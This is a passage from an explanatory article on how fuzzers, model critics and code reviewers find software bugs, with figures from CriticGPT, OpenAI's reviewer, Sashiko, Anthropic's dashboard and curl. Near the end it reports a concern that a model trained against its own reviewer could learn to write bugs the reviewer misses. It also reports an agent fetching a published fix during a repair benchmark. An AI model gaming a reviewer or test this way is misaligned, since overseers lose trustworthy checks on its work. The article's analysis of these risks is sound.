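Carlini and colleagues explain how the line could run so often without harm. Each H.264 video frame consists of one or more slices, which FFmpeg numbers. A table records which slice each block of the picture belongs to, and the value 65,535 means that the position belongs to no slice. While decoding a block, FFmpeg compares the current slice number with the table's entry for the neighbouring block to check whether both blocks belong to the same slice.

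Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so the comparison gives the right answer. But an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, so that one is numbered 65,535. At the edge of the picture, where there is no neighbour, the table's entry is also 65,535. The numbers match, so FFmpeg treats the missing neighbour as real and writes outside the memory it may use.

How thorough the five million runs were depends on how many different slice numbers they tried. If every run used a number below 100, they tested at most 100 of the 65,536 values. Coverage does little to guide the fuzzer towards higher numbers, because a frame with 10,000 slices runs much the same code as a frame with ten. AFL, another fuzzer, also records roughly how often each branch runs, but it treats all counts from 128 upwards alike.

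Carlini and colleagues don't consider the flaw critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes and would be hard to exploit. AddressSanitizer detects it immediately once someone supplies a video that triggers it. A fuzzer with a rule for generating frames with extreme numbers of slices could have found it, but someone would have had to suspect that the number of slices mattered.

### How many bugs never cause a crash

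*The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives a sense of how many vulnerabilities lie outside what fuzzers usually look for. Unit 42's system NOVA, which combines several language models with analysis tools, searched 3,915 open-source projects in two months and reported 14,090 vulnerabilities. NOVA counted a finding only if it could reproduce the bug in a clean environment.

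Memory errors and miscalculations, the classic targets of fuzzing, made up 557 of the findings (4.0%). Flaws that let an attacker exhaust a system's resources bring the total to 1,121 (8.0%). The remaining 92% included missing permission checks, injected code and requests that make a program read the wrong file. In most of these cases the program keeps running normally while it does something it shouldn't.

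Outsiders can't check these numbers. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* pointed out in August 2026 that Unit 42 had not named any affected projects or published any of the identifiers the industry uses to track vulnerabilities. Palo Alto Networks also benefits from a high count, because it sells protection against flaws that have no patch yet.

Even if the count is right, the 8% describes what NOVA found, not the share of all bugs a fuzzer would find. About 98% of the projects were written in Go, JavaScript or TypeScript, which prevent most memory errors by design. The 39 projects in C and C++ produced only 14% of the findings, and memory and resource flaws dominated those findings.

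The mix may also differ in generated code. In Theori's scan of agent-built applications, resource exhaustion alone made up 21% of the findings, more than twice the share that NOVA reported for all the fuzzing-friendly kinds together. But according to Hazimeh and colleagues, a fuzzer often detects such flaws only when a run exceeds its time limit or runs out of memory. The harness above would never reach either limit with `list_transactions`, because it can't request more than 255 rows at a time.

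## How model critics find bugs, and how often they are wrong

A model critic can flag code that passes its tests, matches no dangerous pattern and never crashes, because it compares the code with its guess at what the author wanted. When that guess is wrong, it reports a bug that isn't there.

### CriticGPT

OpenAI trained an early critic, CriticGPT, to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. Those ratings are used to train later models, so training can reward buggy code if the raters miss the bug. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, received a programming question and ChatGPT's answer, then quoted parts of the code and commented on each (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*).

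One task was to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's function checked whether the file's path starts with the text `/safedir`. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that this check would also accept files in folders with similar names, such as `/safedir-old/keys.txt`. It also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, although the task did not require writing to them.

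To train CriticGPT, OpenAI needed code with known bugs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. OpenAI asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

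Contractors could rank critiques more easily when they knew the bug, because they could quickly see whether a critique mentioned it. When the code had no known bug, they often disagreed about which critique was better. Critics trained only on code without known bugs did much worse, although GPT-4 judged that comparison instead of people.

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors who reviewed the same code. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per review. On the inserted bugs, the models caught substantially more than the contractors did, and raters preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. The contractors wrote fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the library in question.

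Inserted bugs resemble CriticGPT's training data, so a better test uses bugs that ChatGPT introduced itself and a person had noticed. On code with these bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the contractor's in 62.8% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference. This test somewhat favours people, since a person had already caught every bug in it.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial objections far more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT did when OpenAI gave it the same job. Longer critiques caught more bugs and contained more of these false or trivial comments. The researchers could adjust this balance by having the critic produce 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

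$$\text{score} = \text{reward model's score} + \lambda \times \text{number of comments}$$

A larger λ favours long critiques, which raises recall and lowers precision. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which value would be best for training ChatGPT, because testing each one would have required a separate round of training.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted some and rarely added any. The resulting critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs, but still more than those of contractors working alone. Raters preferred them to the unaided contractors' critiques in 60.4% of comparisons, no more often than they preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to the unaided ones.

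In a harder experiment, contractors saw two solutions to a competition problem, one right and one wrong, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running either. Comments from an early critic made no significant difference. The researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times to find wrong solutions that looked convincing, while the critic had one attempt at each solution. An agent that revises its code until the tests pass similarly filters out the bugs that the tests catch, so those that remain may also be unusually hard to spot.

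These results all came from short pieces of code in a single file. McAleese and colleagues warned that such snippets did not represent the work of the agents they expected in the future.

### From a suspicion to a comment

Current critics usually start with a diff, which lists the lines that a change adds and removes. They may also receive a description of the task, the rest of the project's code, and tools for searching and running that code.

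The critic reads the change and generates hypotheses about what could go wrong. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026), by the founder of the file-transfer program curl, describes how this differs from older analysers. A model can detect when code contradicts the comment above it. It can also use its knowledge of network protocols and third-party library interfaces to recognise code that breaks their rules. And it can examine code for platforms where the project can't run an analyser.

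Some systems prompt the model to look for different problems in turn. Sashiko reviews changes to the Linux kernel in eleven stages, according to the documentation for the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*. The model first considers the purpose of the change and whether the code matches the change's description. It then examines execution order, memory use, interaction between threads, possible attacks and hardware handling. Later stages merge duplicate suspected bugs, compare them with the reasons the model has found for dismissing them, and check those that remain against the code again. The last stage writes an email with a comment next to each suspicious line.

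Whether a critic keeps or drops a suspected bug depends a good deal on what it can look up. Suppose a critic reviews `list_transactions`, the bank's faulty function, and can open `show_page`, its only caller.

| Flaw | What the function's own lines show | What the critic can find out elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong offset | The code is right if the first page is page 0 | `show_page` asks for page 1, and running that call returns transactions 11 to 20 |
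| SQL injection | The account number goes into the query, but an earlier check may have made it safe | `show_page` takes it straight from the web request |
| Crash on a page size of 0 | The division can fail | `show_page` always passes 10, so no visitor can cause the crash |
| Missing ownership check | The caller may already have checked | `show_page` checks nothing |

A critic that sees only the function has to guess in three of the four cases. It will raise many false alarms on code whose callers do the necessary checks if it reports every suspicion, but miss most of these flaws if it reports only what the function's own code proves. Giving the critic access to the caller can therefore improve both precision and recall, which adjusting the length of a critique cannot do.

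Running `list_transactions` gives the critic solid evidence that page 1 starts with transaction 11. To conclude that this is wrong, the critic also needs the bank's sentence about page numbers or a hint like the call in `show_page`.

### The reviewer OpenAI put to work

Trębacz and colleagues, who built OpenAI's later code reviewer, considered CriticGPT unsuitable for everyday use. Most earlier attempts at automated review gave the model only the diff, perhaps with a few surrounding lines. This is the fastest method, but it hides how the change interacts with the rest of the program.

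In one comparison, experienced engineers judged model reviewers' comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5 found many serious problems from the diff alone but raised a lot of false alarms. When it could also access the repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training for code review, which produced the reviewer in GPT-5-Codex, further reduced incorrect and unimportant comments.

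By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every pull request inside the company. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The author changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests.

The 46% figure can differ from the reviewer's precision because authors can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. In a talk about the system, Trębacz recalled dismissing comments on her own code several times and discovering only after an hour's work that the reviewer had been right. An author may also postpone fixing a real but minor problem. Authors may act on a wrong comment because adding an unnecessary check is sometimes quicker than working out whether the comment is right, especially as they often have Codex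 make the change.

Two invented sets of 100 comments show how little the figure pins down:

| | Mostly correct reviewer | Mostly wrong reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct comments | 70 | 40 |
| Correct comments that lead to a change | 40 | 36 |
| Wrong comments that lead to a change | 6 | 10 |
| Share acted on | 46% | 46% |
| Precision | 70% | 40% |

The difference between 46% and 53% is also hard to interpret. The reviewer may be less accurate on generated code, but people may care less about a change they didn't write, or discard it and ask the agent for a new one. Trębacz and colleagues consider the two figures close enough to suggest that the reviewer still works on generated code.

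They also measured how many tokens (pieces of text) a model needs to review code. They took problems that an earlier review model had reported and people had confirmed, and counted how many GPT-5.1-Codex found when they limited the number of tokens it could produce. Even with a small fraction of the tokens that writing the code had taken, it found a large share of the serious problems. This fits the idea that checking code takes less computation than writing it, because a reviewer needs to find only one error while the author has to avoid them all. A larger budget mostly reduced false alarms.

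However, recall was lower on generated code than on human-written code, and it fell faster as the budget shrank. A company that saves money by giving its reviewer less time would lose the most recall on agent-written code. The test also leaves out every bug that the earlier model missed, so measured recall can be high even if both generations of the reviewer overlook the same kind of mistake.

### When a comment is worth making

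Because every comment takes up somebody's time, Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to make those with the highest value of

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Here *C* stands for a cost. The first term is the harm avoided if the comment is right. The developer has to check the comment whether it is right or wrong, and a wrong one may do further damage, for instance by leading to a needless change.

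Suppose that a real bug would cost 120 minutes to deal with later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. If *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, it is worth making when

$$120p - 10 - 20(1-p) > 0$$

This simplifies to 140*p* > 30, so the break-even probability is 30/140, or about 21%. With these costs, a reviewer should speak up even when it is probably wrong. In general,

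$$p > \frac{C_{\text{checking}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{saved}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}$$

The threshold depends heavily on how long the comment takes to check and how much time the bug would waste. If checking takes an hour, as in Trębacz's anecdote, the threshold rises to 57%. If the bug could cause a break-in that takes 100 hours to clean up, a comment that takes 10 minutes to check is worth making at a probability of 0.5%. For a spelling mistake that would waste 5 minutes of someone's time, the formula gives 120%, so the comment isn't worth making even if it is certainly correct. OpenAI lets projects give the reviewer their own instructions because a script for one researcher's experiment doesn't need as much scrutiny as a payment system.

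The threshold applies to each comment, so a reviewer whose average precision is above it can still make comments that fall below it. Suppose a reviewer makes ten comments with an 80% chance of being correct and ten with a 12% chance. Its overall precision is 46%, well above the 21% threshold. Under the original time estimates, each of the stronger comments saves an expected 82 minutes and each of the weaker ones wastes 13. The reviewer would therefore be more useful if it left out the weaker ten, but it would have to be able to distinguish them from the stronger ones.

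A critic that scores code during a model's training can tolerate far more false alarms. No developer has to check its comments, and a wrong objection only lowers the score of one good answer. If a false alarm does as much harm as 2 minutes of lost time and checking takes no time, the break-even probability drops from 21% to under 2%. Missing a bug is worse in training, because the model then receives a reward for writing it. The training critic may also have extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer often has to infer what the developer wanted.

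A critic's occasional random errors may do little harm, but a critic that always flags the same harmless construction will teach the model to avoid it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model over-optimized for its critic's approval may write overly cautious code. They therefore train the deployed reviewer as a separate task.

### What outside reviewers confirmed

The largest published count of model-reported bugs comes from Anthropic (2026), which uses its models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities and keeps a public dashboard of the results. Six outside security firms try to reproduce some of the findings before they go to the software's maintainers. By November, Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,862 findings after a firm's review and 3,225 without one. The May figures below are for Claude Mythos Preview, while the November figures include other Claude models.

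| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Not reviewed by those firms | 21,119 | 31,590 |

These rates are high for a search of so much unfamiliar code, but they apply only to the reviewed findings. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that Echo, a software supply chain company, doubted that the 1,900 reviewed findings were a random selection. Anthropic's figures support that doubt. In its May update, Anthropic counted 1,752 reviewed findings that the model had rated high or critical in severity, a few of which its own staff had assessed. So about nine in ten of the reviewed findings had such a rating, compared with 27% of all candidates. Anthropic says it gives serious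 findings priority, but it doesn't say how it chooses among them.

The unreviewed candidates could be much less likely to be real than the reviewed ones. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts any distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" as a candidate, before anyone has sorted the findings. The 6,009 confirmed findings make up 16% of the November candidates, so the true share of real ones could be anywhere from 16% to 99%. Reviewing a random sample of a few hundred would be enough to estimate it, with fairly little work.

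The two reports also differ on how many projects the model searched. Help Net Security says 281, while Anthropic says more than 1,000. The smaller number seems to be a misreading. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the May dashboard, which stated that Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities across 281 projects, so 281 is the number of projects that had received reports.

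A confirmed bug may also be less severe than the model claimed. Of the 1,752 findings rated high or critical, the reviewers judged 1,587 to be real but only 1,094 (62%) to be that severe. Help Net Security describes 27 vulnerabilities with public identifiers. The model had rated eight of them critical, and only one kept that rating after independent scoring and the maintainers' assessments.

One of the downgraded vulnerabilities was in Temporal Server, which runs long sequences of tasks for other programs. Mythos Preview described an attacker who could control other users' tasks. The maintainers rated the flaw's severity 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. The model had found a real flaw but misjudged how people run the software, which the source code doesn't fully show.

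Anthropic's definition of a real vulnerability is also generous, since it includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the code. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable sign of impact. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 findings it had reported, although patches take time and many of the reports were recent.

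### One in five at curl

Maintainers may reject most of the vulnerabilities that a model critic reports. In May 2026, the curl project received a report from a Mythos Preview scan of about 178,000 lines of code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's maintainers accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability, classed another as an ordinary bug and dismissed the other three as false alarms.

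The false alarms concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes. In the report, "confirmed" meant that the model had read the relevant code a second time. Running the code might not have helped either, because the program could have behaved just as the model predicted. The model was wrong to think that this behaviour broke a guarantee that the curl project gives its users.

The same report also listed about twenty bugs that it did not classify as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found very few false alarms among them. If nearly all of these are real, the scan's precision was well over 80% across all its findings, compared with 20% for vulnerabilities alone.

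Five findings are far too few to estimate a rate, and curl is an unusually hard test because its easiest bugs were already gone. Its developers had fixed two to three hundred bugs that other AI tools had reported over the previous eight to ten months, in addition to years of fuzzing and static analysis. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was mostly marketing, but that AI tools in general find flaws significantly better than traditional analysers do.

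Stenberg reports that in another AI scan of curl, 41 of 45 findings (91%) identified real problems. But he called their severity trivial and wondered whether to continue the effort, since they were mostly theoretical problems that no user had ever run into.

### The Linux kernel's reviewer

Nobody has a full list of the kernel's bugs, but Sashiko's developers found a way to estimate recall by testing a reviewer on changes known to contain a bug. These changes can be identified because kernel programmers who fix a bug usually add a line beginning with "Fixes:" that names the earlier change that caused it.

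Sashiko found 53.6% of 1,000 recent bugs of this kind when it ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the Linux Foundation. A couple of months earlier, it had found a percentage in the low 30s. Roman Gushchin, who announced the system, credited the improvement to better models, better prompts and changes to the review stages. His announcement appears in *Re: Introduce Sashiko*, a reply by kernel maintainer Stoakes (2026). Gushchin doubts that any reviewer could find all the bugs, because some, such as performance problems, are nearly impossible to see by reading the code.

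This result shows that Sashiko finds many bugs that human review misses, which is a good reason to use both. Its developers suggest that it is in some sense already better than people, since human reviewers had missed every one of these bugs. That comparison is unfair because a bug that a human reviewer catches never enters the kernel or needs a "Fixes:" line, so people were bound to score zero. The comparison between model-written tests and the existing tests for bugs in BugsInPy has much the same flaw.

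The evidence on false alarms is weaker. The Linux Foundation puts them "well within 20%", based on a limited manual check, and adds that most of those are debatable. Kernel developers disagree with one another about how bad the problem is:

- Stoakes wrote in March 2026 that Sashiko was already useful to him but often confused, and noisier than a similar set of prompts running on Claude. He thought it too early to send its reviews by email.
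- In May, Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, complained of many false alarms and misleading comments.
- *Re: Stop false review statements* (2026), a reply in the same discussion, reports that the developers of the ext4 file system had run a trial in which only a change's author and the maintainer received the reviews. They found the rate of false alarms low enough to continue.

These developers work on different parts of the kernel, and Gushchin says Sashiko has good instructions for some parts and few for others. So both sides may be describing their own experience accurately.

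### Answers that change from run to run

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a model critic, unlike a static analyser, may find a bug in one run and miss it in the next. The Linux Foundation warns Sashiko's users about this. The contractors who trained CriticGPT relied on this variation to look for bugs that a critic missed in at least one of three attempts.

Running the critic several times and collecting everything it finds can raise recall, but the gain depends on why it misses bugs. A recall of 53.6% could mean that the critic has a 53.6% chance of finding each bug in each run, or that it always finds the same 53.6% of bugs and never finds the others.

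| Number of runs | Recall if every bug has the same chance in each run | Recall if some bugs are always found and others never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% |
| 2 | 78% | 54% |
| 3 | 90% | 54% |

Real critics presumably fall in between. A single recall figure can't show where, so a developer would have to repeat the test on the same bugs. Each run can also add new false alarms, so precision may fall as recall rises.

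Random variation also makes it harder to check a repair. Suppose a critic reports a bug, the author changes the code, and the critic finds nothing on the second run. If the critic detects this bug in 54% of runs, it would miss the bug 46% of the time even if the change repaired nothing. A test that failed before the change and passes afterwards is much better evidence that the repair worked.

### Blind spots shared with the author

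Repeated runs don't help if the critic never recognises the mistake. This is a particular concern when the same model writes and reviews the code. If a model takes "page 1" to mean the second page and writes `page * size`, it may read the line the same way when it reviews it. Faulty code can also mislead the critic, just as it led models to write tests that treat its faults as correct behaviour.

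Suppose generated code contains 100 bugs, 30 of which come from misunderstandings that the critic shares. If the critic catches 80% of the other 70, it finds 56. More runs might raise that number, but not above 70. A critic with different misunderstandings could find some of the remaining 30.

OpenAI's agent and reviewer use the same underlying model, so shared blind spots could explain the reviewer's lower recall on Codex-written code. But the bugs in generated code may also be harder to spot, or the collections of known bugs may differ in other ways. A direct test would have several models write code and every model review every program, using a list of bugs compiled independently of any critic. If the blind spots were shared, each model would find fewer bugs in its own code than the other models did, after adjusting for its general ability as a critic.

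The evidence for using a different model as the critic is currently weaker. Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics magazine, reports that the security company Aisle tried several models on vulnerabilities that Anthropic had presented as examples of Mythos Preview's abilities. Different models did well on different bugs, and small models did surprisingly well on some. However, Aisle sells a competing way of finding bugs, and the test didn't measure how well models review their own code. Models from different companies may also make some of the same mistakes, since they are trained on much of the same public code.

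Trębacz also sees a risk that a model could learn to write code that its own reviewer doesn't flag. This could happen without any intent, because training that rewards code for passing review rewards bugs the reviewer misses as much as correct code. OpenAI has no clean way to measure this, so it checks whether the reviewer still finds as many useful problems in Codex's code as in people's. That would reveal a large change, but the measure depends on code authors acting on the reviewer's comments, so it doesn't count bugs the reviewer misses.

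### What a clean review is worth

Trębacz reports that some people at OpenAI had begun relying on the reviewer's approval as a sign that code was safe to release. Approval is useful but limited evidence of that. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes contain a bug, and a critic flags 54% of those along with 10% of the clean changes. It passes 46 buggy changes and 810 clean ones, so about 5% of the changes it passes have a bug, down from 10% before review. Developers who stop reading the changes it passes would let all 46 buggy ones through.

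A critic's approval may also look more authoritative than it is. Kozlowski's complaint about Sashiko began when it issued a "Reviewer's statement of oversight", the formal declaration kernel reviewers use to vouch for a change. He objected that a bot is a tool and can't make such a statement. A critic's approval means only that it reported nothing in that run, and the critic can't answer for the decision later as a human reviewer can.

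Trębacz and colleagues say fewer merged changes at OpenAI now need later bug fixes, though they give no numbers. They still describe the reviewer as a support tool and one layer of defence among several. The curl project treats its critics the same way. Two AI tools comment on every proposed change, and Stenberg says they regularly catch real problems, but people review the changes too.

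## What happens when the methods are tried on the same bugs

The Linux kernel's model reviewer found 54% of a set of known bugs, whereas the test suites that Hamidi and colleagues chose for coverage detected only 1–2% of a different set, from which they had removed the faults that were easy to trigger. These results can't be used to rank critics against tests, because the two methods weren't run on the same bugs.

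### What a fair comparison needs

Even when two methods are tried on the same bugs, one may run for hours and the other for seconds, or only one may get useful instructions. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on an experiment at Northwestern University in which coding agents tried to repair 112 real vulnerabilities. Telling the agents how to build and test the code raised their success rate on the C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points. If only one of two agents had received these instructions, it would have looked much better for reasons unrelated to its ability.

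Old bugs also have published fixes. One of the Northwestern agents could search the web, and it fetched the official fix within its first four tool calls. Another found a related fix in the project's history and reproduced it almost line for line. A human developer might do the same, but finding an existing fix doesn't show that the agent could deal with a new bug. Testers can block access to the web and the project's history, but they can't remove what a model memorised in training.

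A comparison also has to count false alarms. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that models that detect nearly every real bug have also reported plausible vulnerabilities in code that had already been repaired. Running each method on the repaired code too would reveal these false alarms. If a critic still reports skipped transactions after the bank corrects the offset in `list_transactions`, its report on the original code was probably luck.

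A method's results also depend on which methods people have already used on the code, because the first one finds the easy bugs. In curl, other AI tools had found many of the easy bugs before Claude Mythos Preview scanned the code.

### How much a second method adds

Suppose a program has 100 bugs. Method A finds 60 of them and method B finds 50. If their misses are independent, B finds half of the 40 bugs that A missed, so together they find 80:

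$$1 - (1 - 0.6)(1 - 0.5) = 0.8$$

If B finds only bugs that A also finds, the total stays at 60. If the two methods overlap as little as possible, they share ten bugs and together find all 100.

The overlap also determines how useful B's reports are to a team that already uses A. In the following table, B raises 50 false alarms, none of which A raises.

| Overlap | Bugs found by both | Bugs found in total | New reports from B | Share of new reports that are real |
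|---|---|---|---|---|
| B finds nothing new | 50 | 60 | 50 | 0% |
| Misses are independent | 30 | 80 | 70 | 29% |
| As little overlap as possible | 10 | 100 | 90 | 44% |

B has 50% recall and 50% precision in every row, so a team deciding whether to add B needs to know which bugs each method found, not just how many.

Methods often overlap more in the bugs they find than they would if they were independent, because some bugs are easy for almost any method and others are hard for all of them. *BugScope* (2025) describes two common kinds of bug that static analysers and a language model both had difficulty detecting, an access beyond the end of an array and a division by zero. Methods with different oracles, such as a fuzzer and a model critic, may overlap less.

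### Four methods on 21 logic bugs

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using a language model to find logic bugs. A logic bug makes a program break one of its invariants, the often unstated rules it must always obey, but rarely causes a crash.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes an experiment on 21 logic bugs that became public between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and four in compression programs (three in zstd and one in Brotli). For each bug, the researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code from before the fix and withheld the fix.

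In agentic code review, the model reads the code, forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong and tests it. In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to show in ordinary language that the code always obeys its rules, and a step it can't justify points to a possible bug. The model also assisted a fuzzer and, separately, drove a symbolic execution engine.

Symbolic execution runs a program with symbols in place of specific input values and collects the conditions for taking each path. A solver then searches for values that satisfy the conditions for a path where the program breaks a rule.

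The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and a run succeeded if any input produced different results in the old and repaired versions. The researchers ran every method three times per bug and counted the bug as found if at least one run succeeded. They gave the model only the source code in the blind trials and added the invariant that the bug violated in the informed trials.

| Method | Found with source code only | Found with the violated invariant |
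|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Model-assisted fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Model-driven symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 2 of 21 confirmed by the engine |

In the informed trial of symbolic execution, the model identified 13 bugs by reading the code, but the engine confirmed only two of them.

### What the missing rule was worth

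Supplying the invariant almost doubled the number of bugs that review found. In most of the cases it had missed, the model could evidently follow the code well enough but had not checked it against the right rule. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's researchers describe "forming the hypothesis given only the source code" as a continuing challenge.

A written specification would probably help less than these figures suggest. A real specification contains many rules, and the program follows most of them, but the model received the one rule that the program broke. For `list_transactions`, that would be like telling a critic to check whether page 1 starts with the oldest transaction. Ma's requirements for the Java library had the same advantage.

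An informal test on generated code suggests the same conclusion. In Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, a blogger had five models write code for ten tasks that commonly lead to failures in production, then review it. The reviews caught the critical problem 13% of the time. In one task, the code had to repeat a failed request after a delay. The models used the same delays for every client, so after an outage thousands of clients could try again at the same moment and overload the server. Most reviews called the code sound. When the blogger asked what would happen if 1,000 clients used it at once, the models explained the failure and suggested random delays.

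The blogger reports a success rate of 100% with such questions, but a question about 1,000 simultaneous clients reveals most of the answer. Still, the models could clearly recognize this kind of failure when asked about it. Their reviews missed it because nothing prompted them to check for it. A checklist of such questions could help with that, but not with a misunderstanding that author and critic share.

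The invariant helped fuzzing much less. It defines what counts as a failure, but the fuzzer still needs an input that triggers one. *Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) explains that triggering a logic bug in mature code often takes several steps of reasoning, during which the program's behaviour shows no distinctive change. A coverage-guided fuzzer then has no signal showing whether it is getting closer to the bug, as with the slice numbers in FFmpeg.

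Symbolic execution is meant to solve this problem by calculating the input, but large programs have too many paths to explore. That may be why the engine confirmed so few of the model's findings. A team that accepted only confirmed findings would have rejected 11 of the 13 bugs the model correctly identified.

In other tests, tools did better than a model reading the code. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* reports that a system in which a fuzzer tries to break rules that a model has written into the code found 34% to 370% more bugs than other model-based systems. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that a machine-checked proof exposed a bug in the company's own software that ordinary review by Claude had missed. Anthropic's ranking therefore may not hold for other programs or for a better combination of model and fuzzer.

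### Newer models and remembered bugs

The researchers also repeated the blind code review with other models, nine in all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

Some of this improvement could come from memory, because the bugs and their fixes are public. To check, the researchers asked each model about the 21 bugs without showing it any code. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none. Claude Sonnet 5 claimed to recall three, but it claimed to recall made-up bugs about as often. Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs made public by the end of 2024, and at most one of the eleven newer ones.

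No model recognised nine of the bugs. Subtracting the results on those nine from the totals gives the following comparison.

| Model | Found among 12 bugs that some model recognised | Found among 9 bugs that no model recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 (8%) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 (33%) | 1 (11%) |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 10 (83%) | 5 (56%) |

Memory may have helped Mythos 5.2 with the 12 recognised bugs. But Opus 4.5, which recalled none of them, also did better on these than on the other nine, so they may be easier. The rise from zero to five on those nine is better evidence that newer models are more capable reviewers, though nine bugs is a very small sample.

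The recall test can't completely rule out memorization. A model that can't describe a bug on request may still flag a line because it differs from the repaired version in its training data.

Previously unknown bugs avoid this problem. Code review found a flaw in Caliptra, a security component for chips, that could let the chip run unverified firmware. It also found a way for an ordinary macOS user to gain full control of the computer. Informal proofs uncovered several dozen problems in the Rust compiler and more than 100 in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which decides whether a small program is safe to run inside the kernel.

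These discoveries show that the methods can find bugs in real software, but they can't show what share of its bugs the methods find. The Rust compiler and the eBPF verifier may also suit informal proofs unusually well, because both exist to enforce rules. For example, Rust's guarantee that safe code never accesses freed memory is well known, so the model had less need to guess the invariant.

### How far Anthropic's result reaches

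The difference between review and proofs in the blind trials is too small to rank them. If review found all eight bugs that the proofs found, plus three more, the methods disagreed on only three bugs. If they were equally good, all three disagreements would go the same way a quarter of the time. Review's recall of 11 out of 21 is also a rough estimate. Even with a random sample of logic bugs, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 72%, and this sample is not random, since 17 of the 21 bugs come from two projects.

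A developer who runs the review once should also expect to find fewer bugs. The model found each of the 11 bugs in at least one of three runs, so a single run found between four and 11 of them on average.

One method found 11 bugs and the other found eight, but we can't tell from these counts how well the two would work together. Depending on how many bugs both methods found, they found between 11 and 19 different bugs in total, or about 15 if their misses were independent.

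Help Net Security gives no false-alarm rate for any of the methods. The experiment's scoring ignores wrong guesses, so a model that submits only a correct input gets the same credit as a model that submits it with 999 wrong inputs, a difference that would matter a great deal to a developer. The researchers also assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning about the invariant, which is less certain when the model can submit 1,000 inputs.

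The scoring also leaves out other real bugs. The runs found 316 distinct ones in the old versions of the four projects, 15 times as many as the benchmark contained. According to Anthropic, 189 of them were already fixed or known to the maintainers, and it was reporting the other 127. A language model was used to verify these findings and remove duplicates, so the count is less reliable than the results on the benchmark's 21 bugs.

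Fuzzing's score of zero mostly reflects the choice of bugs. A benchmark of memory errors could have produced the opposite ranking.

Earlier fuzzing may matter too. If people had already fuzzed these four projects heavily, most of the bugs that fuzzers can find there would be gone. Google's OSS-Fuzz, launched in 2016, had helped fix more than 10,000 flaws by August 2023, according to Help Net Security.

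The bugs that remain in such software can be extremely hard to trigger. Antithesis' *wal reset bug* describes a timing error that had been in SQLite since 2010, though its developers learned about it only in 2026. They have never been able to reproduce it in ordinary use and had to add test code that forces it. Newly generated code hasn't been through years of testing, so a fuzzer may find many more bugs in it.

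The results for review may not carry over to generated code either. The model that reviewed the benchmark's code didn't write it, so the experiment can't reveal blind spots that a model has both when writing code and when reviewing it. The experiment was also run by Anthropic, which sells the models it tested. The scoring limits how much that could have influenced the main counts, because checking whether an input produces a different result in the repaired version leaves little room for judgment. But Anthropic chose the bugs and decided how much effort went into each method, so an independent repetition with an experienced fuzzing team would be worthwhile.

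### Static analysers against language models

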